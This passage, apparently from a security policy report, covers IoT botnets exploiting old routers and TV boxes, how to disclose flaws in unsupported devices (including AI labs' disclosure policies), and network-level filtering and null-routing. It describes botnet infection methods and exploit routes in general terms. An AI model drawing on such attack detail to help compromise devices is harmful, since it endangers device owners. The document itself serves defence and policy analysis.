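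Kimwolf also reached TV boxes, which an ordinary scan can't reach because they normally sit behind the home's router. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) explains that the operators got in by exploiting weaknesses in existing residential proxy networks. A proxy service already has software running on a device in the home. If the service lets its customers send traffic to other devices there, an attacker can pay for access and attack those devices from inside the home network. The security company PolySwarm names IPIDEA as one service the operators used. IPIDEA released a fix on 28 December 2025, but Hackread's *Millions of Android Powered TVs and Streaming Devices Infected by Kimwolf Botnet* points out that it did nothing for boxes that were already infected. An internet provider that blocks incoming scans would not have stopped these attacks, because they arrived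 through a connection that the proxy software had opened from inside.

State hackers use old routers in a similar way. An intrusion that arrives through an ordinary home connection is hard to trace and looks less suspicious than one from a known hostile server. The security company Mandiant calls these collections of hijacked devices operational relay box networks. They can be much smaller than a botnet built for flooding, since a few thousand routers are enough to hide where an intrusion comes from. They also generate little unusual traffic, so neither the owner nor the provider has much reason to notice them.

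### AryStinger and C0XMO

AryStinger, which XLab discovered in March 2026, is built for this quieter work. By June it had infected at least 4,300 routers, about three-quarters of them D-Link DIR-850Ls. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it exploited a Linksys flaw from 2013 and a D-Link flaw from 2016. The routers use chips that were current between about 2012 and 2015.

AryStinger's operators use the routers to look for targets and to relay traffic. The control server divides a large scan among the routers, so no single router has to scan enough to attract attention. XLab connected a test device and received an order to look for websites under Bosnia's .ba domain by trying possible seven-character names, starting about 12% of the way through them (Paganini (2026), in *4,300+ Outdated Routers Hijacked in Stealthy Spy Infrastructure by AryStinger malware*). The method resembles that of state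 hackers, but XLab has not attributed AryStinger to anyone.

These routers, which will get no more updates, are the clearest example of unpatchable devices in a botnet. Some owners may once have been able to install a fix for the D-Link flaw, since The Hacker News suggests that patches stopped only in 2016, the year the flaw became public.

In April 2026, AryStinger's operators added a version for QNAP network storage devices. It exploited a flaw in QNAP's malware remover that the company had patched in November 2025, so a fix was available for these devices but had not been installed. The figure of 4,300 doesn't include them because XLab has not measured how many the operators infected.

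The C0XMO botnet is a more straightforward case of unpatched devices. The security company Fortinet discovered it in March 2026 and published an analysis, which ASCII.jp carried in Japanese as *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用 新型ボットネット「C0XMO」の感染手口とは* (2026). C0XMO is a variant of Gafgyt, a malware family older than Mirai, and attacks routers running DD-WRT, a free replacement for the manufacturer's firmware. It exploits a flaw from 2021 that does not affect versions from changeset 45723 onward. *IoT Botnet C0XMO Adds Competitor-Killing Capability* (Paganini, 2026) describes the flaw as still unpatched on "countless devices", which is an impression rather than a count.

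An attacker can install the C0XMO malware on an unpatched DD-WRT router without a password. The attacker sends the router's UPnP service a message containing an oversized value, which overruns the memory set aside for it and lets the attacker run commands. C0XMO then deletes rival malware, hides several copies of itself and schedules one to start every 15 minutes. It can flood targets in 19 ways. It also tries weak passwords and other flaws on devices at random addresses, so updating DD-WRT blocks only one of its methods of infection.

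An owner can update DD-WRT for free but would have to replace a DIR-850L. That difference matters much less to a provider that filters traffic. UPnP is meant for use inside the home, so a provider could block C0XMO's message when it arrives from the internet, without knowing whether the target router had a fix available.

### How much attackers have needed new flaws

Attackers have built very large botnets without exploiting any new flaws. Mirai reached its first 200,000 to 300,000 devices by trying a list of passwords. According to the security company Trend Micro, the flaws used by another botnet, RondoDox, include already known ones dating from 2014 to 2025. A campaign called Operation WrtHug targeted more than 50,000 older ASUS routers, also through flaws that were already public (ThaiCERT, *Operation WrtHug Targets Over 50,000 ASUS Routers to Build a Global Botnet*, 2025).

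VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) covers 181 flaws in routers, firewalls and similar equipment that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. Of these, 42.5% affected products that were end-of-life or probably so, a category that includes anything without an update for two years. Botnets had used 35 of the flaws, and 21 of those (60%) were in such products. The report's text gives this share as 65%, but its chart gives the lower figure. For the flaws that botnets were not known to use, the share works out at about 38%. Botnet operators therefore seem to rely on unsupported equipment more than other attackers do, although 35 flaws is a small sample.

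A flaw may be older than the year it joins such a list suggests. Somebody published an exploit for D-Link's DSL-2750U router in July 2015, but the flaw received a CVE number only in 2025, after researchers had detected attackers using it. VulnCheck assigned CVE numbers to 18 of the 181 flaws because it had evidence that attackers were already exploiting them. The record may also miss some new flaws, because an attacker who uses a secret flaw sparingly may never hit a researcher's honeypot.

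New infection methods have still been valuable, mainly because attackers compete for the same devices. Any operator can use an old password or a published exploit, so operators fight over devices that someone else has already infected. XLab describes Aisuru and another botnet, RapperBot, competing for one type of video recorder. An operator who alone knows of a flaw can use it to infect devices without competition. Aisuru's group had one member who specialised in finding flaws and adding them to the botnet, and it was still using an unpublished flaw in Cambium's cnPilot routers more than a year after first exploiting it. Mirai's jump to 600,000 devices and Aisuru's growth through Totolink also came after each gained a new way to infect devices. Easier vulnerability discovery would let more operators find their own infection methods.

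## Reporting a flaw when no vendor will fix it

Someone who finds a flaw and doesn't want to exploit it has to decide whom to tell, and when. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, which gives the vendor time to write a patch before the flaw becomes public. No patch is coming for an end-of-life router, so the finder needs another reason to wait, or to publish at all.

### What the waiting period is for

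Tay and colleagues describe the process in five steps. They draw on guidelines from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors.

1. A researcher discovers a flaw in one or more products.
2. The researcher reports it to the vendor, with a list of the products known to be affected.
3. The vendor confirms the flaw, checks which other products share it and writes patches.
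4. The vendor and the researcher publish the flaw and the patches together.
5. Owners install the patch, take other precautions or retire the product.

Until step 4 the flaw is under embargo, meaning everyone who knows the details keeps them secret. A deadline stops the vendor from making the embargo permanent. CERT/CC (2000) set its deadline at 45 days, whether or not a patch exists, and still uses it. Ninety days is common in the industry. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, last revised in March 2026, allows vendors 120 days with no extensions, but only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

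During an embargo, owners can't protect themselves from a flaw they haven't heard of, and attackers may find it. That risk is usually worth taking because a patch is ready when the details come out. Even if there will be no patch for the abandoned product, the vendor can use the time to prepare a warning and to check whether its supported products have the same flaw and need a patch. Tay and colleagues found 41 exploits that worked on at least one end-of-life model, and 13 of these also worked on supported models. One flaw reported for an Asus router past its end-of-life date was also present in a newer model that was still receiving updates.

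CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons for publishing flaws that have no patch. The first is that people find and publish flaws anyway, often with working exploits. The second is that if no trusted organisation published them responsibly, finders would feel forced to go public to make vendors act. The second reason is weak when the vendor has closed, because there is nobody left to pressure.

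CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* covers vendors that cannot be reached, decline to act or stop replying. A finder who cannot reach the vendor may publish alone or ask a coordinator to keep trying. If the vendor has reviewed the report and declined to act, the finder effectively has no further obligation to coordinate. A vendor that stops replying counts as unresponsive after at least two weeks of silence if an agreed publication date has also passed. If no date was agreed, six weeks must also have passed since the vendor's last reply. A finder who then decides to publish should send the vendor a copy a few days beforehand.

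This advice covers when a finder is free to publish, but not whether publishing will help the people who own the product. CERT/CC lists these people, who run the affected systems, as only "sometimes included" in the process before publication.

### Products missing from the advisories

A published warning helps owners only if they can tell it applies to their device. Tay and colleagues measured how often vendors' advisories leave out vulnerable models. They assembled 54 exploits for flaws published between 2010 and 2025, taking 26 from an open-source toolkit and writing 28 themselves based on public exploits. They ran every exploit against 3,569 firmware images, which included successive versions for 566 router and camera models from eight vendors.

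Buying hundreds of devices would have cost too much, so the researchers ran the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor. Their emulator starts only the service under test, such as the administration page, and the files it needs. This is easier than imitating a whole device and its special hardware, but most of the 9,156 firmware images they collected still did not run.

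After each exploit, the researchers looked for a memory crash, a web page that had stopped responding, or a file that the exploit should have created. They got 3,708 hits, each pairing one exploit with one firmware image. They accepted 393 as real because the exploit had demonstrably run a command. The other 3,315 needed checking, since poor emulation can also make a program crash.

The filter had two stages. The researchers first inspected the 50 images with the most hits, since a badly emulated program tends to crash on any input. They discarded 27 of them, which removed 979 hits. A script then compared each remaining crash with one caused by the same exploit on firmware known to be vulnerable. It compared the program's working memory and the files it had opened, and rejected crashes with a similarity score below 0.9. Where no known vulnerable firmware would run, the researchers grouped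 similar crashes and checked one from each group by hand. The second stage removed another 538 hits.

The comparison was needed because an exploit can crash a router through a different flaw from the one it targets. One exploit crashed two Netgear routers, an R8000 and a WNR612v3. Only the R8000 counted as a hit, because it crashed in code almost identical to that of a model known to have the flaw. The WNR612v3 crashed because of an unrelated memory error.

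Counting all firmware versions of a model as one device left 467 device-exploit pairs. In 422 of them, the vendor had not acknowledged that the model was affected, although a CVE record or a researcher's write-up had named the model in 22 of those. In 260 pairs, covering 181 models, the exploit worked on the latest firmware, so owners who had installed every update were still exposed.

The researchers checked 60 of the 422 pairs by hand and confirmed 47, or 78% (the paper prints 81.7%). With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be between about 66% and 87%. But in nine of the 13 errors, the exploit had triggered a different, real flaw that nobody had reported for that device. The study is therefore more reliable on whether a device model is vulnerable than on which flaw it has.

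The researchers searched ZoomEye once a week for four weeks in spring 2025 and averaged the results to estimate how many of these devices were online. They found 1.04 million devices belonging to the 181 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.24 million. That interval accounts only for random variation, not for stale ZoomEye records, devices hidden behind shared addresses or mistakes in the emulation. Another of the paper's intervals, 1.33 to 1.97 million, does not contain its own estimate of 1.16 million. The device count is therefore only precise enough to report as roughly a million.

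Nearly all the vulnerable devices, about 1.88 million, were past support, while about 60,800 still had it. Nearly half of the exploits target flaws from 2019 or earlier, and many models on sale then have since lost support, so these counts don't show that a supported router is 30 times safer. The end of support is also only part of the cause, because many devices reached it with flaws that their makers could have fixed. The researchers counted 139 models that still had support when an exploit for them came out, and the vendors had neither acknowledged nor patched the problem in 109 of them.

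A Netgear flaw from 2017 shows how affected models can be left out of vulnerability disclosures. A researcher reported the flaw in four models. Netgear confirmed one of those and named six others, and emulation revealed five more that nobody had mentioned.

| Models | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Netgear confirmed the flaw and issued a patch |
| 6 | Netgear confirmed the flaw but issued no patch because support had ended |
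| 2 | Netgear declared the model unaffected |
| 1 | Netgear replied that the model did not exist |
| 5 | Nobody reported the model, but the exploit worked in emulation |

Owners of the six unsupported models could at least learn from the advisory that they needed a new router, but owners of the last five had no such warning. An attacker doesn't need a list of vulnerable models, because they could find the vulnerable routers by trying the public exploit on every Netgear router that responds.

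An owner or internet provider could consult the CVE records. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), organisations that issue CVE numbers should issue them for end-of-life products too. If a record covers only products that no longer get fixes, the issuer must tag it "unsupported-when-assigned". Vendors often issue the numbers for their own products, but another organisation can do so if the vendor declines.

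The tag could help a provider identify flaws that will never have a patch, but it misses many of them. The CVE Program's *End of Life Vulnerability Assignment Process* (2020) forbids the tag if even one affected product still has support, and in that case the record need not list the unsupported products. Nobody adds the tag later, when a product loses support. The vendor also has no duty to check whether a flaw reported in an end-of-life product is real. The same document calls it "unethical" to look for flaws in such products to boost one's reputation, which does little to encourage researchers to find these flaws before attackers do.

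### The Zyxel routers

In 2024 VulnCheck found a flaw in old Zyxel home routers. It let anyone who could log in through Telnet, an old remote-login service, run commands on the router. Owners heard about it roughly six months later, when attackers were already using it.

The companies' accounts of those months differ. According to Zyxel, VulnCheck mentioned the problem on 13 July, did not send the detailed report that Zyxel requested on 14 July, and published on its blog on 31 July without telling Zyxel. GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors attack traffic, writes that VulnCheck told its partners on 1 August and that the flaw was still not public in late January. The CVE Program's *CVE-2024-40891* (2025) shows that the CVE number was reserved under Zyxel's name on 11 July, two days before Zyxel says it first heard from VulnCheck, but vendors often reserve numbers in advance, so the date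 doesn't settle the matter.

GreyNoise saw attacks on the routers in January 2025 and confirmed with VulnCheck that the attacks used this flaw. GreyNoise published its findings on 28 January without first coordinating with Zyxel, because there were so many attacks. A day later it reported that some versions of Mirai included the exploit. On 4 February, Zyxel published an advisory listing 12 affected models, all several years past support, and told owners to replace them.

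Owners would have had trouble finding this out earlier. VulnCheck noted that the models were missing from Zyxel's end-of-life page and that Amazon still offered some of them for sale. The CVE record is tagged "unsupported-when-assigned" but lists only one of the 12 models, so a provider relying on the record would have missed the other 11.

The danger was limited because only about 1,500 of the routers had Telnet open to the internet. Zyxel pointed out that Telnet and remote access were off by default, and that an attacker needed a password. But VulnCheck found that the routers came with default accounts with easily guessed passwords, and Zyxel's advisory lists those accounts as a separate flaw.

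If CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period had started on 13 July, the flaw would have become public on 27 August, five months before GreyNoise's warning. Owners could then have turned Telnet off, and providers could have blocked it. Earlier publication might also have led to earlier attacks, since nobody knows when attackers first learned of the flaw. Telling a few partners allowed GreyNoise to recognise the attacks, but it did not help owners, who were not told.

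### Whether to publish

A finder who expects no patch can keep the flaw secret, publish everything, publish a warning without technical details, or tell network operators before publishing. We can compare the expected harm of these options with a simple model, using the earlier example of a router with 100,000 units online, where owners retire 10% of the remaining units each year. Harm is measured in device-years during which at least one attacker knows the flaw and nothing blocks the attack.

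Let *d* be the rate at which units go offline. If 10% retire each year, *d* = 0.105 and the routers have about 950,000 device-years left in total. Let *r* be the average number of times per year that attackers would discover the flaw on their own, and let *s* be the share of the harm that defenders prevent once they know about the flaw.

If the finder withholds the flaw, a router is at risk only if attackers discover the flaw before the owner retires the router. The chance of that is *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is also the expected share of the remaining device-years that are exposed. If the finder publishes, attackers know at once, but defenders can respond, and the exposed share is 1 − *s*. Publishing is therefore less harmful when

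1 − *s* < *r*/(*r* + *d*).

Suppose full publication lets defenders prevent 30% of the harm, through filters and earlier replacement. A warning without details prevents only 10%, because nobody can write a precise filter from it, and attackers find the flaw five times as fast because they know where to look. In the last option, operators get three months' notice before full publication.

| Choice | Exposed share if attackers would find the flaw once in 20 years | Exposed share if they would find it once a year |
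|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 32% | 90% |
| Publish in full | 70% | 70% |
| Publish a warning without details | 63% | 88% |
| Tell operators, then publish in full | 68% | 68% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. Withholding goes from the best option to the worst as attackers become more likely to find the flaw. With these inputs, withholding and publishing in full are equally good if attackers would find the flaw about once every four years.

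Cheap discovery raises *r*, which weakens the case for withholding. A finder who needed only a public AI model and a few dozen dollars should assume that somebody else can do the same. VulnCheck expects other researchers using AI to rediscover many of the flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet reported, and worries that attackers will too. People were already making overlapping discoveries without AI. While finishing its work on the Zyxel routers, VulnCheck found a July 2024 blog post about getting administrator access to one of the same models. It also found a 2023 post describing the same kind of command injection in a Netgear router. Neither post had led to a CVE number. CERT/CC advises vendors who receive a second, independent report of a flaw to consider publishing sooner.

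*r* is still likely to be low for an obscure product that attackers have no reason to examine. The model also counts every published flaw as exploited, although attackers use very few of them. This overstates the harm of publishing more than the harm of withholding, since attackers who search for a flaw themselves probably mean to use it. However, any botnet operator can use a published exploit, whereas a group that discovers a flaw may keep it to itself.

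The value of *s* matters just as much, because if defenders did nothing with the information, *s* would be zero and publishing could never beat withholding in this model. The case for publishing flaws in unmaintained software therefore depends largely on whether filtering, quarantine and replacement work. Publishing also has some benefits that the model leaves out, such as warning people not to buy the product and alerting the makers of other products that share its code.

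The table understates the benefit of telling operators first. The benefit looks very small there because three months is a small part of a router's remaining life. But Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, so a filter that is ready on the day of publication could prevent far more infections than one that arrives a week later. CERT/CC already shares some flaws before publication with critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk, and it could do the same for internet providers.

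CERT/CC warns that an embargo becomes much more likely to fail as more parties join it. If each of 50 providers had an independent 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. A filter rule can also reveal the flaw to anyone who reads it. Giving a short head start to only the few providers with the most affected customers would keep much of the benefit with less risk.

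Someone can also contact owners directly after a flaw is published. In February 2022, the security company SEC Consult published flaws in Zyxel devices, some of which were no longer supported. DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteer researchers, describes in *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in multiple Zyxel EOL devices* how it scanned for the unsupported devices to warn whoever ran them, and recommended retiring them.

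Warnings without details are probably the weakest compromise for common products. Tay and colleagues built many of their exploits from written descriptions or other limited information. They had chosen flaws that an average programmer could write an exploit for in under a day, so not every description would reveal as much. But AI models are likely to make the work easier. For a widely used router, full publication after a short head start for providers seems better. Withholding details is easier to justify for rare equipment that controls something dangerous, if no filter could protect it.

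### The policies of AI laboratories

AI laboratories now face this decision on a scale that no individual researcher does. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known patches, or 6%, in May. The share of flaws with a known patch has doubled since then, but the number without one has roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of those reports are recent, and Anthropic may not hear about every fix, so the number of flaws without a known patch is weak evidence of how many projects are abandoned.

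Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic is authorised to study. That includes abandoned open-source projects. The closed firmware of a router whose maker has gone out of business is a harder case, because it isn't clear who could authorise Anthropic to study it.

Anthropic first reports a confirmed flaw privately to the software's maintainers and gives them time to fix it before the details come out, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). They usually get 90 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers reports to vendors and open-source maintainers. If a project has no maintainer, the waiting period only delays the warning to its users.

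An AI lab could have its model write the missing patch. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* anticipates AI systems that are increasingly good at finding and patching flaws. But someone would still have to release the patch under the abandoned project's name or persuade users to switch to a new version.

Laboratories could instead treat an abandoned project as CERT/CC treats a vendor that nobody can reach, and publish the flaw once a reasonable search for a maintainer has failed. Before publishing, they could also warn the web hosts and internet providers that run the software or carry its traffic, so that these companies have time to prepare filters. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that organisations using Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws may now share their findings with other firms' security teams, government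 agencies and industry bodies, which would allow such warnings.

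## Filtering and null-routing traffic in the network

Filtering is one of the defences that could make it worthwhile to publish a flaw nobody will patch. Internet providers and the carriers that connect them can discard harmful traffic without touching a device or finding its owner. This can shield the victim of an attack, cut bots off from their control servers, or prevent infection by keeping scans and exploits away from vulnerable devices.

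### How a network decides where to send traffic

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run by separate organisations. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass this on to theirs. A router keeps the resulting routes in a table and looks up each packet's destination there to find where to send it next.

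If several entries match, the router uses the one for the smallest block. Engineers write a block of 256 addresses as a /24 and a single address as a /32. If a router has a /24 entry that sends traffic to a provider and a /32 entry for one address in that block, traffic for that address follows the /32 entry. To null-route the address, an operator adds a /32 entry that discards its traffic.

Null-routing uses little router capacity, even during an enormous attack. Kumari and McPherson (2009) explain in *Remote Triggered Black Hole Filtering with Unicast Reverse Path Forwarding (uRPF)* that most routers can hold many more routes than filter rules, and can forward packets much faster than they can check them against those rules. More precise filters therefore use up capacity that is scarcer.

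### What a filter can match

The usual null-route selects traffic by its destination address. In the method Kumari and McPherson describe, the operator sets up a discard route in advance on every router at the edge of the network. When an attack begins, one machine announces the victim's address to those routers and ties it to the discard route. The routers then drop everything sent to that address. The victim goes completely offline, as the attacker wanted, but the flood no longer fills links that other customers depend on.

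A network can also ask its neighbours to drop the traffic. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard tag for such requests. A neighbour may ignore the tag, and should honour it only if the sender has the right to announce the address, since otherwise anyone could take someone else's address offline. A provider therefore can't use the tag to make other networks block a botnet's control server, whose address belongs to someone else, so each carrier has to decide for itself whether to block it.

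Null-routes can also spread by accident. After the Indian government told providers to block Telegram's addresses, some of the resulting null-routes leaked into global routing, very likely because the providers had reused a setup meant for protecting their own addresses during attacks (Bhatia, 2026, *Telegram BGP hijack due to weird blackholing config*).

To null-route by source, routers also look up the address each packet claims to come from, and drop the packet if that address is null-routed. This discards all traffic to and from the address, not just its traffic to the victim. Kumari and McPherson advise operators not to accept requests for such blocks from neighbours or customers.

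A port block filters traffic by port number, whatever the address. Access providers usually set one permanently for all customers, so it is already in place when an attack starts. It inconveniences customers who want to run a service on that port.

A flow rule matches packets on a combination of features, such as source, destination, protocol, port and length. Under the internet standard RFC 8955, operators can distribute these rules through BGP, so a new rule takes effect about as fast as a null-route. For example, a rule could drop packets sent to a website from port 123, which time servers use, and let ordinary visitors through.

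A provider that uses source address validation drops packets with a forged source address by checking that each customer's packets carry an address assigned to that customer. This prevents reflection attacks, in which an attacker sends requests to many servers using the victim's address as the source, so that the replies flood the victim. It does not stop a bot that uses its real address. A bot logging in to a device must use its real address to receive the device's replies.

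| Tool | What sets it off, and how fast | Who can apply it | Legitimate traffic lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-route by destination | An attack or a known bad server; seconds to minutes | Any network for its own routers; neighbours at the address holder's request | Everything sent to the address |
| Null-route by source | A known attacking address; seconds to minutes | A network for its own routers | Everything to and from the address |
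| Port block | Nothing; it is permanent | Usually the access provider | Any wanted service on that port |
| Flow rule | An attack with a recognisable pattern; seconds to minutes | A network, or a customer if its provider accepts rules | Whatever else fits the pattern |
| Source address validation | Nothing; it checks every packet | The provider where the packet enters | Almost none on a home line; more where traffic leaves and returns by different routes |

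Many networks neglect source address validation, partly because it mostly benefits other networks' customers. *Martians Among Us* (2025) identifies 124 networks that had joined a routing-security initiative but were known not to have adopted its recommended protection against forged addresses. Providers can also drop packets from outside that have an internal source address. This protects devices that trust local addresses, but *An Internet-wide Penetration Study on NAT Boxes via TCP/IP Side Channel* (2023) reports that many providers lacked basic filtering of incoming traffic. The exact share is hard to measure, and in *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!* (2020), 12.3% of the /24 blocks gave contradictory results.

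### One blocked address, many households

IPv4 addresses are scarce, so many providers put a group of households behind one public address. The provider's equipment tracks which connection belongs to which household, but null-routing that address affects every household behind it.

Suppose a provider has 64,000 households, with 64 sharing each of its 1,000 addresses, and 1% of households have an infected TV box. If the 640 infected households are spread at random, the chance that all 64 households behind an address are clean is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. The other 474 or so addresses each have at least one infected household. Null-routing them would affect about 30,400 households, of which 29,700 have no infected box, or about 46 clean households for every infected one. If every household had its own address, null-routing would affect only the 640 infected households.

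The effect on the households depends on which provider null-routes their addresses. If a game company is under attack and its provider does this, the households lose access to that provider's network. If their own provider does it, they lose access to nearly the whole internet.

A flow rule could be more precise if the provider gives each household a fixed range of ports. Dividing the 64,512 ports above 1023 equally among 64 households would give each one 1,008, and a rule matching the address and one range would affect only one household. But outsiders usually don't know how a provider divides its ports, and the provider can restrict the infected household's connection directly.

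### Shielding the victim of an attack

Null-routing often stops much less of an attack than its simple design suggests. In *Down the Black Hole*, Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues (2019) studied it at a large European internet exchange point, where about 830 networks exchanged traffic. For 104 days from late September 2018, they recorded null-route requests and one in 10,000 packets. They grouped about 400,000 requests into 34,000 events, counting requests for the same address as one event if they were made no more than ten minutes apart.

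Nearly all the traffic was going to single addresses, and null-routes for those addresses stopped only 50% of the packets. Half of a 300-gigabit attack is still enough to fill a 100-gigabit link. Null-routes for whole /24 blocks typically stopped 97%, but they take all 256 addresses in the block offline.

Of the 100 networks that sent the most traffic to null-routed addresses, 32 dropped nearly all of it and 55 dropped almost none. Several of the networks that ignored the null-routing requests were among the largest at the exchange. They probably did so because most routers ignore announcements for blocks smaller than a /24 unless an operator changes the settings.

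The measurements are old, but support is still uneven. In *RTBH Support Across the Industry*, a July post to a network operators' mailing list, Bensley (2026) wrote that some networks don't support null-routing requests at all and the rest handle them in different ways. Bensley was starting a survey to find out what each network supports.

Null-routing can also be too slow. When a surge in traffic preceded a null-route at the exchange, the victim's network usually requested the null-route within ten minutes. That is fast enough for an attack lasting hours, but too slow for Aisuru's bursts of about a minute. *IXmon* (2020), another exchange-point study, found no sign that anyone had null-routed the targets of the reflection attacks it detected. Victims had rerouted traffic in only three attacks, all longer than half an hour.

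Operators also leave null-routes in place by mistake. Nawrocki and colleagues suspect that many of the longest-lasting ones were left over from past attacks, and about 13% of null-routing events had hardly any traffic to explain them. More than 2,000 of the null-routed addresses looked like home connections, perhaps because online gamers attack one another. If a provider reassigned an address that was still null-routed, the new household could have connection problems that would be very hard to diagnose.

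Flow rules would have avoided much of this damage. The researchers tested port-based filtering on the about 6,000 attack events for which they had enough traffic data. In 90% of them, a fixed list of ports commonly used in reflection attacks would have been enough to filter out the attack. This approach is less promising against attacks from hijacked routers and cameras, because a bot that floods a target directly can use any port.

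### Cutting bots off from their control servers

A carrier can disable many bots at once by blocking their control server, which requires discarding very little traffic. The largest documented effort is by Lumen, an American company that runs one of the internet's main backbone networks. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers* reports that Lumen had blocked more than 550 servers linked to Aisuru and Kimwolf since early October 2025. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* gives the period as four months, or four to five servers a day.

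The botnet's operators adapted and restored control within hours. Kimwolf had about 800,000 infected devices by mid-October and later passed two million, so the blocking did not stop its growth. The blocking may still have limited attacks or made the botnet more expensive to run, but there is no similar botnet that Lumen left unblocked for comparison. In *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, a January 2026 discussion among network operators, one participant called such filtering effective at disrupting the botnet. That is an opinion rather than a measurement, and Lumen has a commercial interest in whether filtering works because it uses its researchers' findings in a security product.

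Lumen can block only traffic that crosses its own network, so a bot in Brazil whose route to the control server runs through other carriers would be unaffected. Blocking an address can also cut off unrelated websites that share it, as *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content* pointed out about state censorship. An operator who rents space on a busy shared server is therefore harder to block than one with a dedicated server.

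Kimwolf's operators responded by making the servers harder to find and block. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a version that looks up the addresses of its control servers in records on the Ethereum blockchain. It can read the records through any of five public services, which a carrier could not null-route without cutting off their legitimate users. A carrier can still block a control server once researchers have found its address, but the operators can then publish a new address on the blockchain.

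In February 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Kimwolf had started using I2P, an encrypted network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing messages through its users' computers. A provider can see that a TV box connects to an I2P user, but can't read the message or tell where it came from. The sudden arrival of so many bots disrupted I2P for its ordinary users.

A peer-to-peer botnet may not need a fixed control server, because its bots pass orders to one another. Null-routing one bot leaves the others in contact, and null-routing thousands would cut off ordinary households. KadNap, a botnet of mostly Asus routers, does have control servers, but its protocol conceals them. Lumen still identified them and blocked all traffic to and from them on its network. The routers remained infected, and null-routing, unlike a sinkhole, doesn't let defenders send them a harmless reply.

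### Keeping scans away from vulnerable devices

A provider that blocks incoming connections to a port can protect devices it knows nothing about, including those with no patch. Telnet, which uses port 23, is an obvious candidate because few households need to accept Telnet connections from the internet. On 26 January 2026, port 23 received 76% of the TCP traffic in statistics published by CERT.br (2026), Brazil's computer emergency response team. Port 2323, which Mirai also tries, received another 11%. The total was only about seven gigabytes and looks unsolicited, since most ordinary traffic goes to and from websites.

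Providers have blocked dangerous ports for years. Greene, a network engineer who helped develop source-based null-routing, cites the Slammer worm of 2003, which spread through port 1434, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 as reasons to block ports. Providers differ widely in which ports they block. Xfinity, the consumer brand of the American provider Comcast, blocks port 445, used for Windows file sharing, and port 25, which infected computers use to send spam, but its list omits Telnet and the usual web ports. It also blocks port 1900 because of denial-of-service attacks. UPnP uses that port to discover devices, so the block probably also stops C0XMO's exploit for DD-WRT routers when it arrives from the internet.

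iiNet's *Port Blocking* shows that a provider can go further. This Australian company blocks incoming connections to ports 80 and 443 by default, which keeps outsiders away from many routers' and cameras' administration pages. Customers can still browse the web, because those connections start inside the home. Someone who wants to run a website from home would need the block removed, which iiNet says is impossible on one of its cable services.

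The best evidence does not show that closing ports reduces infections. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) tracked Mirai infections at 342 broadband providers in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020. They identified infected devices from scans that reached unused addresses, and used separate scan data to count customer connections with open ports. The number of open Telnet and FTP (file transfer) ports fell over time at more than three-quarters of the providers, but the researchers found no significant effect on Mirai infections.

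General clean-up work was more closely associated with lower Mirai infection rates than closing ports was. Providers in the top quarter for reducing other malware on connected devices had 48% lower Mirai infection rates than those in the bottom quarter. When providers were ranked by how well they reduced malware on ordinary computers, the difference was 29%. The researchers suggest that providers might do better to invest in clean-up than in closing ports.

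The researchers measured how many ports were open and could not separate what a provider had done from what its customers had done, so the study does not show that a port block fails to stop scans. Mirai also closes the login service it enters through, so some of the ports that closed may have belonged to newly infected devices, which would hide some of the benefit of deliberate blocking. By the end of the period, Mirai variants were using exploits as well as passwords, so closing Telnet left them other ways in. Still, a provider that blocks only Telnet should not expect a large drop in infections.

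A carrier further from the customer can also block a port, and one may have done so in January 2026. In *2026-01-14*, hrbrmstr and Orbie (2026) report that Telnet sessions reaching GreyNoise's sensors fell abruptly on the evening of 14 January, from an average of 914,000 a day to 373,000. Eighteen networks that had sent a lot of Telnet traffic stopped sending any. hrbrmstr and Orbie suspect that a large North American carrier had begun to block port 23, perhaps after a private warning about a Telnet flaw that became public six days later. The flaw let anyone log in as the administrator without a password.

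They acknowledge they can't prove this, and a change in the routes to GreyNoise's sensors could have a similar effect. If it was a filter, it was far from complete. Traffic from the large cloud companies mostly held steady or rose, probably because they connect directly to many other networks and bypass the carriers in between. GreyNoise saw attackers using the new flaw a day after its publication.

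Port blocking is much less useful for a web server, which has to accept connections from strangers on port 443. Flow rules can't pick out the requests that contain an exploit because they don't examine contents, and encryption hides the contents from the networks along the way. The web host, or a proxy that can decrypt the requests, has to do that filtering.

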